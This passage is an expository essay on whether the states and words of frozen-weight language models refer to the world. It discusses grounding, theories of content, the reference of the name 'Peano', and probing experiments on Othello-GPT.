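# Reference and world-tracking in language models trained once and deployed without perception

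## Models with fixed weights, and three theories of what states are about

Language models are computer programs trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. The training text ends at some date, but a company may keep the finished model in service for a year or longer. Governments change and towns merge in that time, so the model will eventually name a minister who has since resigned.

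Reference is the relation between a representation, such as a word, and the particular thing it picks out. For example, "Paris" refers to a city in France. A state's content is what the state represents, and this determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether anything a language model computes or writes has reference and content of its own, or whether human readers supply both. An outdated answer may seem to show that the model's states and words are no longer about the world, or never were. How strong this evidence is depends partly on how engineers build and run these models, and partly on what makes any state about something.

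### How engineers make and run a model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units in which every connection carries a number, its weight. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training sets them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the process into two stages. The first, pretraining, feeds the network stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next becomes more probable in that context. Write u_i for the i-th token, k for the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ for all the weights together. Pretraining then looks for the Θ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

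L(Θ) = Σ_i log P(u_i | u_{i−k}, …, u_{i−1}; Θ)

The training text often contains trillions of tokens, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Most of it comes from the web, books and code. Nobody labels it by hand, and the formula has no term for what a word stands for.

A pretrained network continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. To make it usable, developers train it further in a second stage, called post-training. They use sample questions with good replies, then judgements about which of several replies is better, and, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of whether an answer is right. This stage matters to the philosophical argument because a standard such as factual accuracy depends on how the world is, whereas the pretraining standard depends only on which token came next. Millière and Buckner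 also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a network does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict them.

A frozen model's weights no longer change once it is in use, and companies commonly sell their models this way. Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind a given identifier will stay the same for as long as the identifier lasts. Its page for *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a typical schedule, with training data up to June 2026, release on September 1, 2026, and retirement no sooner than September 1, 2027. On the last guaranteed day, the model's weights will not have been affected by any event of the previous fourteen months.

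A model's knowledge can become less reliable months before its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but that its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of what models know about a redrawing of Vietnam's administrative map, mentions two possible reasons why an older state of affairs can dominate a model's answers: the effective cutoff often lags the reported one, and older text is abundant.

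Frozen weights still leave a great deal that varies. Every input produces its own activations, the temporary values that the network computes on the way to an output, and a change of one word in the question changes them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model in use as a memory-less function from a prompt p to an answer a. With the weights written in, that is

a = f_Θ(p)

Strictly, the function yields probabilities and a program draws from them, so the same prompt can produce different wordings. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the surrounding software resends the earlier exchanges with each new message. Events before the cutoff could have affected Θ, but later events can affect the answer only through p. A causal path by which a present fact can affect what a deployed model says may be called a live route. For example, a user who mentions yesterday's election in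 a question opens a small one.

Engineers deliberately open larger channels for information to reach the model. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents or the web and places what it finds in the model's input. In tool use, the model's output contains a request to another program or instrument, such as a calculator or a stock-price feed. The code around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as further input. Neither method requires changing the model's weights.

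### Probes and interventions

Researchers can look for content in a network's activations as well as in its answers. Millière and Buckner explain the method with grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. To find out whether a network represents the number of the subject, a researcher collects its activations on many sentences and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to sort them into singular and plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information, but the network might not use it. The researcher therefore removes only the number information from the activations and checks whether the verbs go wrong. If they do, the network was using it. Now suppose the network writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe classifies the activations as plural, and pushing them towards "singular"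 corrects the verb. This is defeasible evidence that the network had misrepresented the subject. But the word "misrepresented" presupposes a standard for what the state was supposed to indicate, and that standard must come from a theory of content, since neither the probe nor the intervention supplies one.

### The grounding problem and the word "grounding"

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed what he called the symbol grounding problem for the artificial intelligence of the day, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Imagine trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to further strings of characters, those lead to others, and at no point does the learner get from the characters to what they stand for. If a program has only symbols to work with, then whatever its symbols mean, they mean to the people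 who read them. Today's networks compute with vectors, that is, lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the difficulty carries over. Vectors that summarise how words occur with other words seem as shut in as the dictionary. (The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar point with an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable.)

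This debate is difficult partly because "grounding" has several meanings, of which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five. Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, as "dog" is connected to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to other representations in the same system that come from the senses or guide movement, such as the look of a dog or the feel of a tug on the lead. Relational grounding connects a word to other words, like "pet" and "furry". Communicative grounding is what people do in conversation to make sure they mean the same thing by a word. Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of information, such as a database about breeds.

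The two philosophers argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because each of the other kinds ties one representation to another and leaves the second unexplained. In the relational case, indefinitely many networks of words could be internally coherent, and coherence alone cannot settle which of them describes our world. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, and the two philosophers challenge it with a thought experiment. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network's word for a football would have the richest possible links to sights and kicks. Yet the network would have been trained only on recordings, with no contact with a ball, and one could still ask what makes its states about balls. A defender of Harnad can reply that the links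 must come from the learner's own dealings with things, not from recordings of someone else's. But this defender has already conceded something, because grounding now depends on the learner's relation to things and no longer on the sensory format.

Cojocariu (2026), a critic of the paper, agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that referential grounding is the only kind relevant to the problem, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

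In the software industry, "grounding" usually has the epistemic sense. It means giving a model documents to base its answers on, so that it invents less. Van Duijn and colleagues use the word this way when they list grounding among the reasons for letting a model consult Wikipedia. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a grounded chatbot without having answered Harnad's question. The documents also consist of words, so adding them to the prompt won't persuade someone who doubts that a model's states are about anything.

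### Three theories of content

A theory of content has to specify the relation that makes a state about one thing rather than another, without assuming meaning. Three families of theory matter most for models with fixed weights. They differ in how they treat referents in the distant past and in where they locate error.

The causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, applies most naturally to names and words for natural kinds. A name refers to whatever is at the origin of the chain of uses that passed it from speaker to speaker. Suppose someone names a baby Rosa, her relatives pass the name down, and eighty years later a great-nephew who never met her says that Rosa was a dressmaker in Trieste. If she was really a bookkeeper in Graz, he has still said something about her, though it is false, because he uses the name with the reference it had for the people he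 got it from. This deference lets a speaker refer to someone who died centuries ago, even if he is wrong about nearly everything concerning her. But an unbroken chain does not by itself guarantee an unchanged referent. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Kripke also required that each new speaker intend to keep the reference, and philosophers now dispute whether something without intentions can be a link in the chain. The theory explains less about internal states. It explains how the great-nephew's word refers to Rosa, but not what makes some state of his brain represent her as a dressmaker.

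Information is the natural starting point for internal states. On the view associated with Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, a state is about what it reliably carries information about, under conditions that the theorist must specify. A car's fuel gauge needle is about the level in the tank because the level moves the needle. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, without anyone having agreed that it should.

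Informational theories have trouble explaining error. If a frog's brain state responds to flies and occasionally to a passing bee, it seems to carry the information "fly or bee", so the frog is never mistaken. Informational theorists reply that only some of the causes determine what the state is about. Dretske at one time counted the causes at work while the creature was learning the response. Fodor proposed that bees trigger the state only because flies do, and not the other way round, so responses to bees are errors. Theorists must also choose which conditions count, and this affects whether a state keeps its content when conditions change. If the wire to a fuel gauge is cut and the needle stays at half, the needle carries information, at best, about the level when the wire broke. A theorist who counts only present conditions will conclude that the needle is no longer about today's fuel,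 while one who counts the conditions under which the gauge worked can still treat it as an incorrect fuel reading.

Function-based theories, also known as teleosemantics, hold that a state is about whatever selection or learning gave it the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have produced the best-known versions. An airport dog, for example, sits when it smells explosives because its trainer rewarded it for sitting when explosives were present. The sitting therefore has the function of indicating explosives, and if the dog sits beside a ham sandwich, it has made a mistake, even if ham sandwiches are far more common than bombs. The theory can thus easily explain error as a failure to perform a function.

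A detection dog's function comes from its history, so the dog keeps that function when it moves to an airport where no one has ever carried a bomb. How long a function outlives the process that created it is less settled, and this matters for a network whose weights were last updated a year ago. Function theorists also disagree about what the function is. Millikan focuses on whatever uses the signal. Snapping at things kept frogs alive when the things were food, so the frog's state means something like "food". Neander focuses on what the detector has the function of responding to, which gives a meaning nearer to "small, dark and moving". Shea allows several kinds of relation, including a structural match like the one between a map and its streets, provided that the system exploits the match and that selection or learning has stabilised the result.

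Some philosophers combine information and function. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding: a state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The paper concludes that language models can meet both without cameras or bodies. In a blog post about the article, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the causal relation may be very indirect, and that humans too learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and diagrams. They concede that a model's complete dependence on such intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. They also limit their claim to content in this sense, which a state can have even in a system that understands nothing and has no mind.

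### Four questions about an old map and a stopped clock

A street map of Paris from 1850, before Baron Haussmann built his boulevards through the old quarters, illustrates the difference between reference, content, current truth and sensitivity to change. The map refers to Paris, which still exists. Its content is roughly that the streets of Paris run in a certain pattern. That content is now only partly true, because the islands in the Seine are where the map shows them but many of the streets are gone. The map would not change if Paris changed, and it did not change when the boulevards were built.

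The second answer needs care, because whether the map is wrong or merely old depends on whether a date is part of its content, and examining the paper more closely won't settle that. A librarian who catalogues the map as "Paris in 1850" treats it as showing the city at that date, so later demolition can't make it false. A tourist who tries to walk by the same map treats it as showing Paris as it is now, and gets lost.

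A clock's function is to show the current time. If it has stopped at ten past four, its hands stay still while the time changes, so it is right twice a day by luck. A clock that runs but is always ten minutes slow is never right, yet it tracks the time because its hands move in step with it. A state tracks what it represents when a change in the thing represented changes the state. Since a state can be true without tracking, and can track without being true, the third question and the fourth need different tests. Checking a reading against the world answers the third. The fourth concerns what would have happened had the world been different, which no single reading can show.

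The same holds for correct answers from a frozen model. If asked in 2027 for the capital of France, a model without access to current news will presumably answer "Paris", and it would have given the same answer if the French government had moved to Lyon the month before. A stale answer, one that was correct at the training cutoff but has since become false, differs only in that the world did change. That difference directly affects whether the answer is true now, but any conclusion about its reference or content requires a theory of content, and the three theories support different inferences.

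## The name "Peano" in a model trained only on text

Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician best known for his axioms for arithmetic, died in 1932. His name appears often in the text used to train language models, and a model readily writes sentences containing "Peano" although it has never had any contact with him. The causal-historical theory fits names better than any other kind of word, so if it can explain reference in language models at all, it should explain this case.

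The question here is whether the word "Peano" refers to anything when the model uses it. Kripke distinguished what a word refers to from what a speaker means to pick out by using it. If I see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say "Jones is raking the leaves", the word "Jones" refers to Jones, even though the man I mean to pick out is Smith. Most philosophers in this debate ask only whether the model's word refers, and leave open whether the model refers to anything by using it.

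### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published their octopus argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never been on land, but it is good at statistics, and after listening long enough it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander reports being chased by an angry bear and asks what to do with a few sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out what would help.

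Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. A system that receives only form has one side of this relation, and they conclude that no amount of form will teach it the other. A language model in pretraining seems to be in the octopus's position.

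The story's prediction about behaviour has not held up, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. But they are trained on vastly more text than two people's telegrams, and good advice would not settle what "bear" refers to in their replies. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) also point out that Bender and Koller argue only about what a system can learn from form, and do not directly consider whether it could produce meaningful language. A receptionist who writes "Dr Peano called" produces a name that refers, even if she has no idea who Dr Peano is.

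The philosopher Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the octopus test assumes users of a word must be able to tell its referent apart from other things. Descriptivism, the older theory that a name refers to whatever fits the description its user associates with it, shares this assumption. Kripke's best-known arguments are against descriptivism, and Mandelkern and Linzen apply them to language models.

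### From Luke to the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants at a picnic whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. His message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness in 1931. But it is a false claim about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to him. The ants' trail is about nobody, although a passer-by could read meaning into it. They ask whether a model's output is more like the trail or the message.

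Luke's knowledge about Peano doesn't seem to explain the difference, because he could refer to Peano without knowing anything substantial about him. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article crediting Peano with Gödel's theorem. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano would then be false, though it would be true of Gödel. If names referred to whatever fits the user's beliefs, Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel, but it seems to be a false one about Peano. Luke also has some trivial beliefs, such as that people call Peano "Peano", but even these can't determine what a name refers to in general. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that both men's contemporaries called them "Georg Kreisel" and that the familiar names came later; even then, Luke would refer to Peano.

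On their account, a word's reference depends on its natural history, the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing it stands for. They support this with two cases from Putnam. In the first, Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet each planet's word refers to the local liquid. In the second, many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because they defer to those who know the difference.

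Suppose that engineers train a model on the article that Luke read, and that it outputs his sentence. The sceptic objects that the model has received only form, which doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the forms have a particular history of use, and that this history determines reference whether or not the user can inspect it. Luke can't inspect it either, and would describe it wrongly if asked. So if the model's use of "Peano" belongs to the chain in the right way, it refers to Peano, even though the model has no experience of him.

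The argument depends heavily on that "if", and Mandelkern and Linzen say plainly that they have no decisive argument for it. In a preprint with the same title (2023), their central question was whether models are part of a linguistic community. In the published version, they ask whether the model's use of the word traces back to Peano through the right kind of chain. Their positive evidence is modest in both versions. Chatbots use language in apparently ordinary ways, and so look more like Luke than like the ants.

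Mandelkern and Linzen close with Izzy, who has been confined to a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves. Over time he learns to use it well, and he writes both "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and has referred to Peano. The case is effective against the idea that reference requires seeing or touching things. It gives less support to the rest of their argument, because Izzy is a human being with intentions, including wanting to get out. A critic who thinks that reference requires intentions can accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that the model does.

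### What a chain of uses leaves open

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Gary Ostertag argues against the claim that natural history is what makes a word refer. He says that explaining something normally means explaining why it happened rather than some particular alternative, which requires a difference between the two. For example, paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. We can explain why John got paresis and José and Maryan did not by saying that he had untreated syphilis and they didn't. This explanation is good even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis.

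The appeal to history passes this test in Putnam's case. "Water" on Earth refers to H2O and not to XYZ because H2O, unlike XYZ, played a part in the word's history. It is harder to explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever named, drank or pointed at contained oxygen, so oxygen played a part in that history too. Tracing the word back to an original naming ceremony doesn't help, since oxygen was present there as well. Ostertag then considers deference to chemists, who might restrict "water" to pure samples of H2O when they speak scientifically. But ordinary speakers would then have to defer to exactly the right class of chemists' remarks, and it is hard to see how history alone would select that class. What chemists count as water also varies with the job, since a warm water bath and an experiment sensitive to isotopes call for different standards.

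The same difficulty arises for names. A causal chain that leads back to the naming of a baby in 1858 also leads back to the baby's left hand and to the parents who chose the name. Presumably "Peano" refers to the whole person because the parents meant to name a person. So Ostertag is right that causal history alone isn't enough to fix the reference. But that doesn't mean everyone who picks up the name has to settle the matter again. Luke never had to rule out the left hand, because he took over a name whose reference other people had already fixed. A language model trained a century and a half after the naming might do the same.

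Whether a model can take over a name depends on what that requires, and Ostertag's second, more direct objection concerns this requirement. Kripke's chain requires each new user to intend to keep the name's reference, so causal links alone are not enough. Ostertag accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not need them, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring, but doubts that either condition holds.

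In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy object to the scope of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. They say that names and natural-kind words like "water" are a narrow class, and that Mandelkern and Linzen never limit their conclusion to it. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" also have histories of use, but those histories lead back to concepts, not to an object that somebody once named. "Here" and "now" depend on the speaker's place and time, and it is hard to say what place a model's "here" could refer to.

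Drawing on the philosophers Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, Koch argues that what Kripke said about "gold" also holds for any word that people introduce through examples and then extend to anything of the same kind, including words for social kinds such as "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball). This answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't cover "here" and "now". The complaint matters little for "Peano" itself, and Baggio and Murphy accept that the argument is valid when restricted to suitable words.

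Baggio and Murphy disagree more deeply with Mandelkern and Linzen because they think words never refer. In their view, people use words to refer, and can do so because their minds mediate between language and the world. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference is in what the reader then supposes about the source. Baggio and Murphy also ask whether a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would be philosophically interesting, even if it became fluent. They think the answer is obvious. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because no one has ever used the accidental trails to refer, and their account denies that words without such a history refer.

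Baggio and Murphy propose that a model's output is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words refer to anything. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano had nothing to do with him, then "Peano taught in Bologna" would not be an error, and nobody could check such texts against the facts. For a reader checking a biography, aboutness in this sense serves the same purpose as reference. But it still has to be explained why the text is about Peano and not Gödel. Under this proposal, the explanation depends on how people use the name, which causal-historical theorists already use to explain reference.

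A further worry is that models process tokens, which need not be whole words. Baggio and Murphy mention that one of OpenAI's tokenisers splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". A fragment like "lessness" has no history of reference to pass on. However, people also have to recover words from speech, which does not come divided into words. Stone and Stojnić (2026) observe in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the same stream of sound can be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it". In their view, what matters is whether later processing organises the input into the right words.

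The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a model can inherit the chain of use that links a name to its bearer, but finds that this chain is not enough to explain how the model uses the name. Any name has many associations, and the context must select among them. "Peano" may call for the axioms, for a curve that fills a square, or for the simplified Latin that Peano designed as an international language. The historical link to one man is the same in all three contexts, so it can't explain why a model writes about the curve in one and about Latin in another. That explanation has to come from the model's weights and activations.

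### Whether a borrower must intend to defer

Most of the debate depends on the objection from intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. They conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing, however useful they are.

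Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to support the first premise. A woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see what it is and would naturally take her to be talking about a cricket bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge it false, and they conclude that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They then argue more generally that any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions apply.

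Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the same point to borrowed names. Kripke remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor, despite the causal link. So to use a name as a community does, a speaker must intend to defer to the community as well as get the name from it. They do not require a conscious thought about reference. When a student reads about Peano on a web page, she acquires a concept of him, and she has the necessary intention if that concept later explains why she says "Peano". If she gave the name to an aardvark, a different concept would explain her use of it.

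Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated something like this. They reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. They think it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use words as her community does, and they leave open whether a model could have one. They warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer successfully long before they can say anything sensible about reference. Both sides accept that the intention may be slight, so their dispute is over whether a network can have one at all.

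Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why it cannot. One is that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket, so nothing in the model could determine which meaning is intended. This is true of the vector a model first looks up for a token, but not of the activations it then computes. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which Andy Coenen and colleagues found that the activations for different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters. Stone and Stojnić explain that a mechanism called attention adjusts the representation of each word to the words around it, so "racket" beside "tennis" gets a different vector from "racket" meaning noise. The same reply applies to another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, that a model has a single vector for the millions of men called Muhammad.

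Their remaining reasons concern what a model could be said to believe or intend. Models are trained end to end to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about tokens. The same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in the vectors labels the data as language. But the nerve signals that reach a human brain carry no labels either, and the step from training on tokens to beliefs about tokens comes close to the redescription fallacy. These replies weaken the case against implicit intentions in models, but they give no reason to think models have them. Separate clusters for the two senses of "bat" show that the network distinguishes the senses, but not that it intends one of them.

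Koch instead grants the second premise. He assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that their names refer anyway. His argument depends on the distinction between learning a name and using it later. After learning a name, people mostly produce it automatically. A person who says "Obama" forms no new intention to conform to earlier speakers, but she still refers to Obama as long as she has not decided to use the name for something else.

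Learning the name is more demanding, because something has to ensure that the new user will continue the existing practice. In people, an intention does this. Koch reads Kripke as requiring this intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark, which a system's design could also exclude. Language models learn names during training, and engineers build them to keep using words as the training text does. The model's design therefore provides the continuity that an intention provides in Luke. Koch calls this a reference-sustaining training mechanism.

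The philosopher Mitchell Green objected in 2025 that models do not use words in "just the same way" as people, since they compute with vectors and cannot describe a beach ball in front of them as red, or apologise. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he never claimed any psychological likeness. People's intentions matter because they are free to continue a practice with a name or abandon it, whereas a model has no such freedom and is designed to continue the practices in its training text. Someone who can't apologise can also still refer to Peano.

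Green had also offered a simpler route, on which sensitivity to grammar is enough for a system to produce real words with their standard meaning. Koch's counterexample is "Buguhajorishka", a name he made up. If somebody turned out to have this name, Koch would not have been referring to that person, even though he knows English grammar. Something must connect a particular name with its bearer, and grammar is too general to do it, which is a good argument for keeping the chain.

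It is less clear that the model's design prevents "Peano" from ever referring to an aardvark. A user can type "I have an aardvark called Peano" and ask for a bedtime story about him. In the story, "Peano" does not refer to the mathematician. Koch can say that the model is still continuing a practice, the one the user has just begun, and he allows that a chatbot may borrow a name from a user in this way. But then the model's design guarantees only that its "Peano" continues some practice. Which one depends on the prompt and on how the network processes it, so Rhee's question about context still needs an answer.

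Stone and Stojnić instead reject the first premise, drawing on human speech. Psychologists who study how people produce words describe a sequence of automatic steps. An idea activates an entry in the speaker's mental lexicon, related entries become active too, and the speaker says the word whose entry is most active. Sometimes that is the wrong word, as when a person who means to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". She has produced the word "bat" although she intended "racket". Stone and Stojnić conclude that intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient to determine which word someone has produced. On their account, that depends on which entry was active and whether it goes back, through earlier users, to the coining of that word. No part of this requires a mind, so a network could in principle meet the same standard.

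Slips of the tongue show that a speaker need not intend the particular word she utters. They show less about whether language could exist without intentions, since the person who says "tennis bat" is still trying to tell someone something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could add that she has a concept of bats, and they would not grant that a model has one. The examples at least show that the link between intention and word is looser than Sita's case suggests. If a doctor accidentally sent a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child, it would be odd to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

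### Designers, photocopiers and new names

If the model has no intentions, the intentions behind its words may be those of the people who built it, as with a railway station sign. Nobody composes the sign's message that the 9.15 is late, but engineers decided in advance which facts it would display and in what words. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots are different, because no designer has decided which facts a chatbot should express or which phrases should express them. Automatic optimisation over enormous amounts of text produced that behaviour, and the engineers have trouble explaining it. So no engineer at the company meant Peano by any particular "Peano". Designers can still plausibly have a general aim that the model should use words as people use them, and Koch's argument needs only this aim, provided that training achieves it.

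A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the photocopier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), defend the idea that even a language model's newly composed sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the philosopher Jessica Pepp also holds that a model's outputs have a derived meaning, like the products of a copying device.

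Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but only because copying preserves the meaning of the original, and they deny that training does. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they argue that its outputs are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier gives the same result in this test. If the marks in *Silent Spring* had meant something else, the machine would have made exactly the same copy, and the copy would have meant something else too. Luke is in the same position, since a different history behind the same article would have left his brain just as it is. The central claim of Putnam's Twin Earth is that reference can vary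 while everything inside the user stays the same. So the test doesn't count against the chain, though it may count against Lederman and Mahowald's talk of sensitivity.

Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out a limit of the copying picture, which they call the novel reference problem. Models can coin new names for new things. Suppose a gardener describes a tomato she has bred and asks a chatbot what to call it. The chatbot suggests "Amberdown" and adds that Amberdown should do well in a cold greenhouse. The name appears to refer to her tomato, but no earlier text used it for that tomato, so the chatbot had no reference to copy or chain of uses to join.

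The gardener may do the naming, by accepting the chatbot's suggestion. This fits what usually happens next, but the chatbot used the name for the tomato before she had accepted anything. Alternatively, the chatbot may have introduced the name by description, as the name of whatever plant the gardener had just described. Koch thinks that models could in principle introduce names this way and that users could then adopt them. But introducing a name seems to require something like a decision, and he has assumed that models make none. Lederman and Mahowald consider the possibility that models do have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Very simple creatures could qualify, and neither consciousness nor great intelligence is necessary. An interpretationist could then say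 that the chatbot named the tomato just as a person would.

None of this undermines the case for "Peano", a name people had used for well over a century before chatbots existed. But the tomato example shows that language models do not inherit all their reference from training text, since the chain for "Amberdown" began in a prompt after the training cutoff. Most chatbots do not learn from their conversations, Koch notes, so any reference they acquire there lasts only as long as the conversation. Unless people take up the name, the chain ends with the gardener's conversation.

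### What happens to the chain after training stops

Suppose the causal-historical theory is right and a model's "Peano" does refer. Engineers finish training the model in 2026, and someone is still using it, unchanged, in 2036. On Koch's account, the demanding step was learning the name, which the model did during training. Later uses require only that the speaker has not repurposed the name, and a model with fixed weights cannot do that permanently. The events of those ten years have not affected the weights, but reference doesn't depend on them, because the causal chain runs from the model back through the training text to people who knew Peano. He died before the first computer was built, so access to current events would not give the model a more direct connection to him.

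The same is true of Izzy. Suppose his keepers stop sending him text in 2026 but still let him write. If he referred to Peano before, he will still refer to him in 2036, just as a sailor alone at sea still refers to her friends at home. Some of his beliefs will be outdated by then. If historians discover in 2030 that every encyclopaedia had Peano's date of birth wrong, Izzy and the model will both go on repeating the wrong date. But they can only be wrong about Peano's date of birth if the name still refers to him, so an outdated statement doesn't show that the chain has broken.

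Critics of the theory have no reason to disagree about the effect of age. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's "Peano" was meaningless on the day of release and is equally meaningless ten years later. They object that the model lacks the necessary intention, and a more recent training cutoff would not supply it.

A model's age may matter more when reference depends on deference to experts. Mandelkern and Linzen wrote of deference to "contemporaneous experts" in their preprint but dropped "contemporaneous" from the published version. The difference could matter for a model that has stopped learning. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Suppose a model whose training text ended in 2005 still calls Pluto a planet. If the meaning of its word depends on today's astronomers, the sentence is false, but if it depends on those who wrote the training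 text, the sentence may be true in the older sense. Some philosophers also think that what a name refers to now can depend partly on how people use it later. If so, events after the cutoff could affect what a frozen model's words refer to, even though its weights stay the same. These complications don't affect the name "Peano", because its bearer is fixed and people have gone on using it for him. A name's reference is less secure when a government merges two places and keeps the name of one of them for the result.

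## Othello-GPT and the board it never saw

A name's history doesn't determine what a state inside a network represents, though it may determine what the name refers to. These states are hard to study with ordinary language because nobody can list everything that a sentence about Peano depends on. A board game is easier because a researcher knows the exact position after every move and can compare it with what the network computes.

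### The experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour several times without its square appearing in the record of the game. For example, Black may open at C5, turning the white disc on D5 black, and White can turn it back by replying at C6. Someone who has only the record "C5, C6" must work out the colour of D5 from the rules.

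In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on records of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had sixty tokens, one for each square except the central four, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from roughly 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million computer-generated games in which legal moves were chosen at random. As with ordinary text, training only made the correct next token more probable, so the model got no reward for winning.

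The team then gave the model the beginnings of unfamiliar games and checked whether the move it ranked highest was legal. The version trained on random games failed 0.01% of the time, the championship version 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%. Memorisation can't explain these results. When the team removed every game that opened at C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, the retrained model still failed only 0.02% of the time.

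To find out whether the network computed the position, the team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes, which take only a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least a fifth of the squares at every layer. A slightly more complex probe misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% of the squares in an untrained network, so although a complex probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, the trained network must have done most of the computation here.

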